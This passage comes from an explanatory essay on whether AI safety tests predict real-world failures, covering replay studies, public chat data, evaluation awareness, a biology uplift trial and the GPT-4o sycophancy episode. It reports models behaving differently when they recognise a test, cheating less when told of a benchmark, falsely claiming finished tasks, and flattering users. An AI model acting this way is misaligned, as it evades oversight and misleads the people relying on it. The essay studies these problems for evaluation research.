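The study also used the same graders before and after release. If the graders wrongly flag 10 safe replies in every 100,000, both the forecast and the rate measured after release include those 10 false alarms, so the two agree more closely than the true rates do.

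### What the study shows about expert-written tests

The 54% figure is based on challenging prompts from real users, which OpenAI selected because earlier models had failed on them. The study therefore gives only indirect evidence about small expert-written tests like the running example. Expert-written items might predict failures less accurately because they resemble real requests less. But they might predict better in categories like extremism, where experts can write harder prompts until some models fail.

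Replay also cannot replace experts when failures are very rare. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about 1 failure in 200,000 messages, so replay would normally miss failures that happen once in 10 million. It can also miss new kinds of failure. The team found no new kind of misbehavior in a sample of 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but it could rule out only kinds more common than about 3 in 100,000. Even that assumes its audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times.

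Agents are harder to replay than chatbots, because their behavior depends on files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, and gave it the original records and the code the agent had been working on. When a model was shown a real record and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator didn't have the original records and code, that figure was only 11.6%. Realistic records are a good sign, but they don't show that the forecasts for agents are accurate.

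### A version that outsiders can run

Few people outside an AI company can see its users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replaced OpenAI's private data with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In the main study's comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Tests using WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

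For each kind of misbehavior, Sheahan and Carroll also ranked five OpenAI models by how often they showed it on WildChat and by how often they showed it in real use. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.57. This is higher than the 0.35 for challenging prompts, but the two figures cover different models and different kinds of misbehavior.

WildChat was much less useful for agent problems, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Errors for six such problems were about 37 times as large as for the others. People in 2023 mostly had short chats with these models, so the old conversations contain few of the situations in which agents go wrong.

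A comparison of 11 models from several companies supports the use of designed tests. It checked the models' WildChat results against their results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations to provoke serious misbehavior. The two methods ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97, even though Petri's scenarios are entirely artificial.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs serious misbehavior, or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as made-up facts. In the second case, the agreement is weak evidence about severe failures. The comparison also uses WildChat as a substitute for real failure rates for most of these models.

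### When models recognize a test

One reason test scores might not match behavior in use is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each group of traditional tests as tests, and 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI reports that it labeled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests. The model mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabeled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

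A model that can recognize a test when asked may not mention testing in its reasoning otherwise. GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly mentioned an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on such tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It discussed the broader topic of oversight in 62% to 76% of those runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. These tests covered coding, mathematics, scheming and cheating, so the figures may differ for expert-written requests for dangerous information.

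The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that models are becoming more likely to recognize tests. It may also become harder to detect when they do. Monitors typically read a model's reasoning as well as its actions, and any mention of a suspected test would appear in the reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in its tests of models before release, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

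Recognizing a test distorts a model's score only if the model then behaves differently. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time when it believes a conversation is real and 0.2% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 99% of test items and 5% of real conversations, its measured failure rate is 0.21% and its failure rate in real use is 0.96%. Adding more test items would make the 0.21% estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

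Models don't always behave better when they recognize a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Results changed significantly when a model was told what the test measured, but not when it was told only that it was in a test. Correct and false descriptions of what the test measured moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed a test's purpose wrongly.

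A small experiment on cheating fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and sometimes added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The line both revealed the test and hinted at its purpose, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also used a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

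OpenAI also reports that awareness of testing has influenced the results of some alignment tests. Since the effect can go in either direction and differs between models, a developer can't correct for it with a fixed safety margin. The effect can also change the ranking of two models if it occurs in only one of them.

Scores can also differ from behavior in use simply because of the test's format. Multiple-choice tests, for instance, give a chatbot a list of answers to choose from, which few users do. Gringras found that changing the format, such as from multiple-choice questions to open answers, can change measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points, and that the size of the gap couldn't be predicted from results in one format.

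### Evidence from other settings

Biology offers a rare chance to compare models' scores on expert-built tests with what people can do with the models' help. By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory planning and troubleshooting. These scores raised fears that a chatbot could help a novice make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use leading models with safety filters turned off.

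Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubled it. The result is therefore too imprecise to show that the written tests greatly overstated the danger.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded in either group. At the 6.6% rate seen without AI, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%.

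Other results in the trial are weak evidence of a modest benefit from AI. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without AI (p = 0.059), and the AI group did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The trial is therefore evidence against mid-2025 models having a very large effect, but not against a moderate one, and today's models are much stronger.

The trial also suggests why written tests might be poor predictors here. Experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to handle equipment. But the trial didn't compare models with high and low test scores, so it can't show whether higher-scoring models help novices more.

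Wang and colleagues' audit of agent-safety benchmarks compared many models, but it used other tests in place of real failures. AgentHarm scores predicted compliance with harmful requests on a separate test quite well. After adjustment for general knowledge, they had almost no correlation (0.13) with whether a model avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was 0.28 for InjecAgent and 0.37 for R-Judge, and none of the three was significant.

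With about 20 models, the audit had only about 35% power for these comparisons, so it could easily have missed useful relationships. Wang and colleagues state that none of their outside measures estimates harm in deployment. Their results are consistent with tests being better at predicting behavior similar to what they measure than at predicting other behavior, which would be a problem for anyone who uses one score to measure safety in general.

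The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of medical use in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee safe answers, but the scores may still be useful, because a model with a worse score might have given even more unsafe answers.

A second study in the same report is a better comparison. Researchers trained models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or agreeing with false beliefs. They still scored about the same on benchmarks as the more reliable models, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have had no warning of the errors.

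In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI wrote in early May that the update had done well in its standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were good. Its release tests did not measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

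The GPT-4o case is mainly a failure to test for the relevant risk. There was no score for sycophancy, so the scores could not have predicted the problem. The experts' informal impressions gave a better warning than the scores did, but this is only one case, and nobody has counted how often such impressions are false alarms.

### Finding failures instead of forecasting them

Defenders of expert-built tests can reply that the tests were meant to find failures so that the developer can fix them, not to forecast failure rates. A failure that has been fixed doesn't appear in the data from real use. Suppose a test reveals a broken safeguard against stalking in half of a company's models. The company repairs them all, and every model then fails equally rarely after release. The original scores don't correlate with real failures because the company used the test results to repair the models.

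This is a good reason not to judge a test by the scores of early versions. Researchers can use the score of the version that the company actually released, but this creates a statistical problem of its own. If companies release only models with good scores, the released models all have similar scores, and a useful test looks weaker than it is. If *r* is the correlation among all models and *u* is the standard deviation of the released models' scores divided by that of all models' scores, the expected correlation among the released models is

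*r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

If companies release only the better-scoring half of their models and the scores follow a bell curve, *u* is about 0.6. A correlation of 0.7 among all models then falls to about 0.5 among the released ones.

Even if this reply is right, tests still need some checking. If finding and fixing failures makes models safer, models should fail less often in use after the fixes. OpenAI reports that it paused internal use of a new agent model after several incidents, built tests from the failures it had seen, and found that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behavior in use. This is encouraging, but the company also rebuilt its monitoring and other safeguards. The tests also came from real incidents, so they are closer to OpenAI's challenging prompts than to items that experts invent before anything has gone wrong.

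If a developer trains a model on the items it failed, the model may learn to handle those items without becoming safer on similar requests. The developer can check for this before release by testing the model on a second set of items kept out of training.

Another way to check a test is to see whether it had any items for the failures that appear after release. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) recommends that testing and monitoring inform each other in this way. It compares this with medicine, where trials before approval can't anticipate every side effect or unapproved use. For example, failures recorded in a US database of medical device incidents led to new guidelines on who should take part in earlier trials. An AI test could be measured by the share of serious incidents that fall into one of its categories, and the GPT-4o update would count as an incident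 it missed.

Checks of this kind are hardest for the rarest failures. At ChatGPT's volume in 2025, a failure that occurs once in 10 million prompts would happen about 250 times a day, but a judge's false alarms would probably far outnumber the real cases. A developer could therefore have thousands of such failures in its records without knowing whether its tests had missed them.
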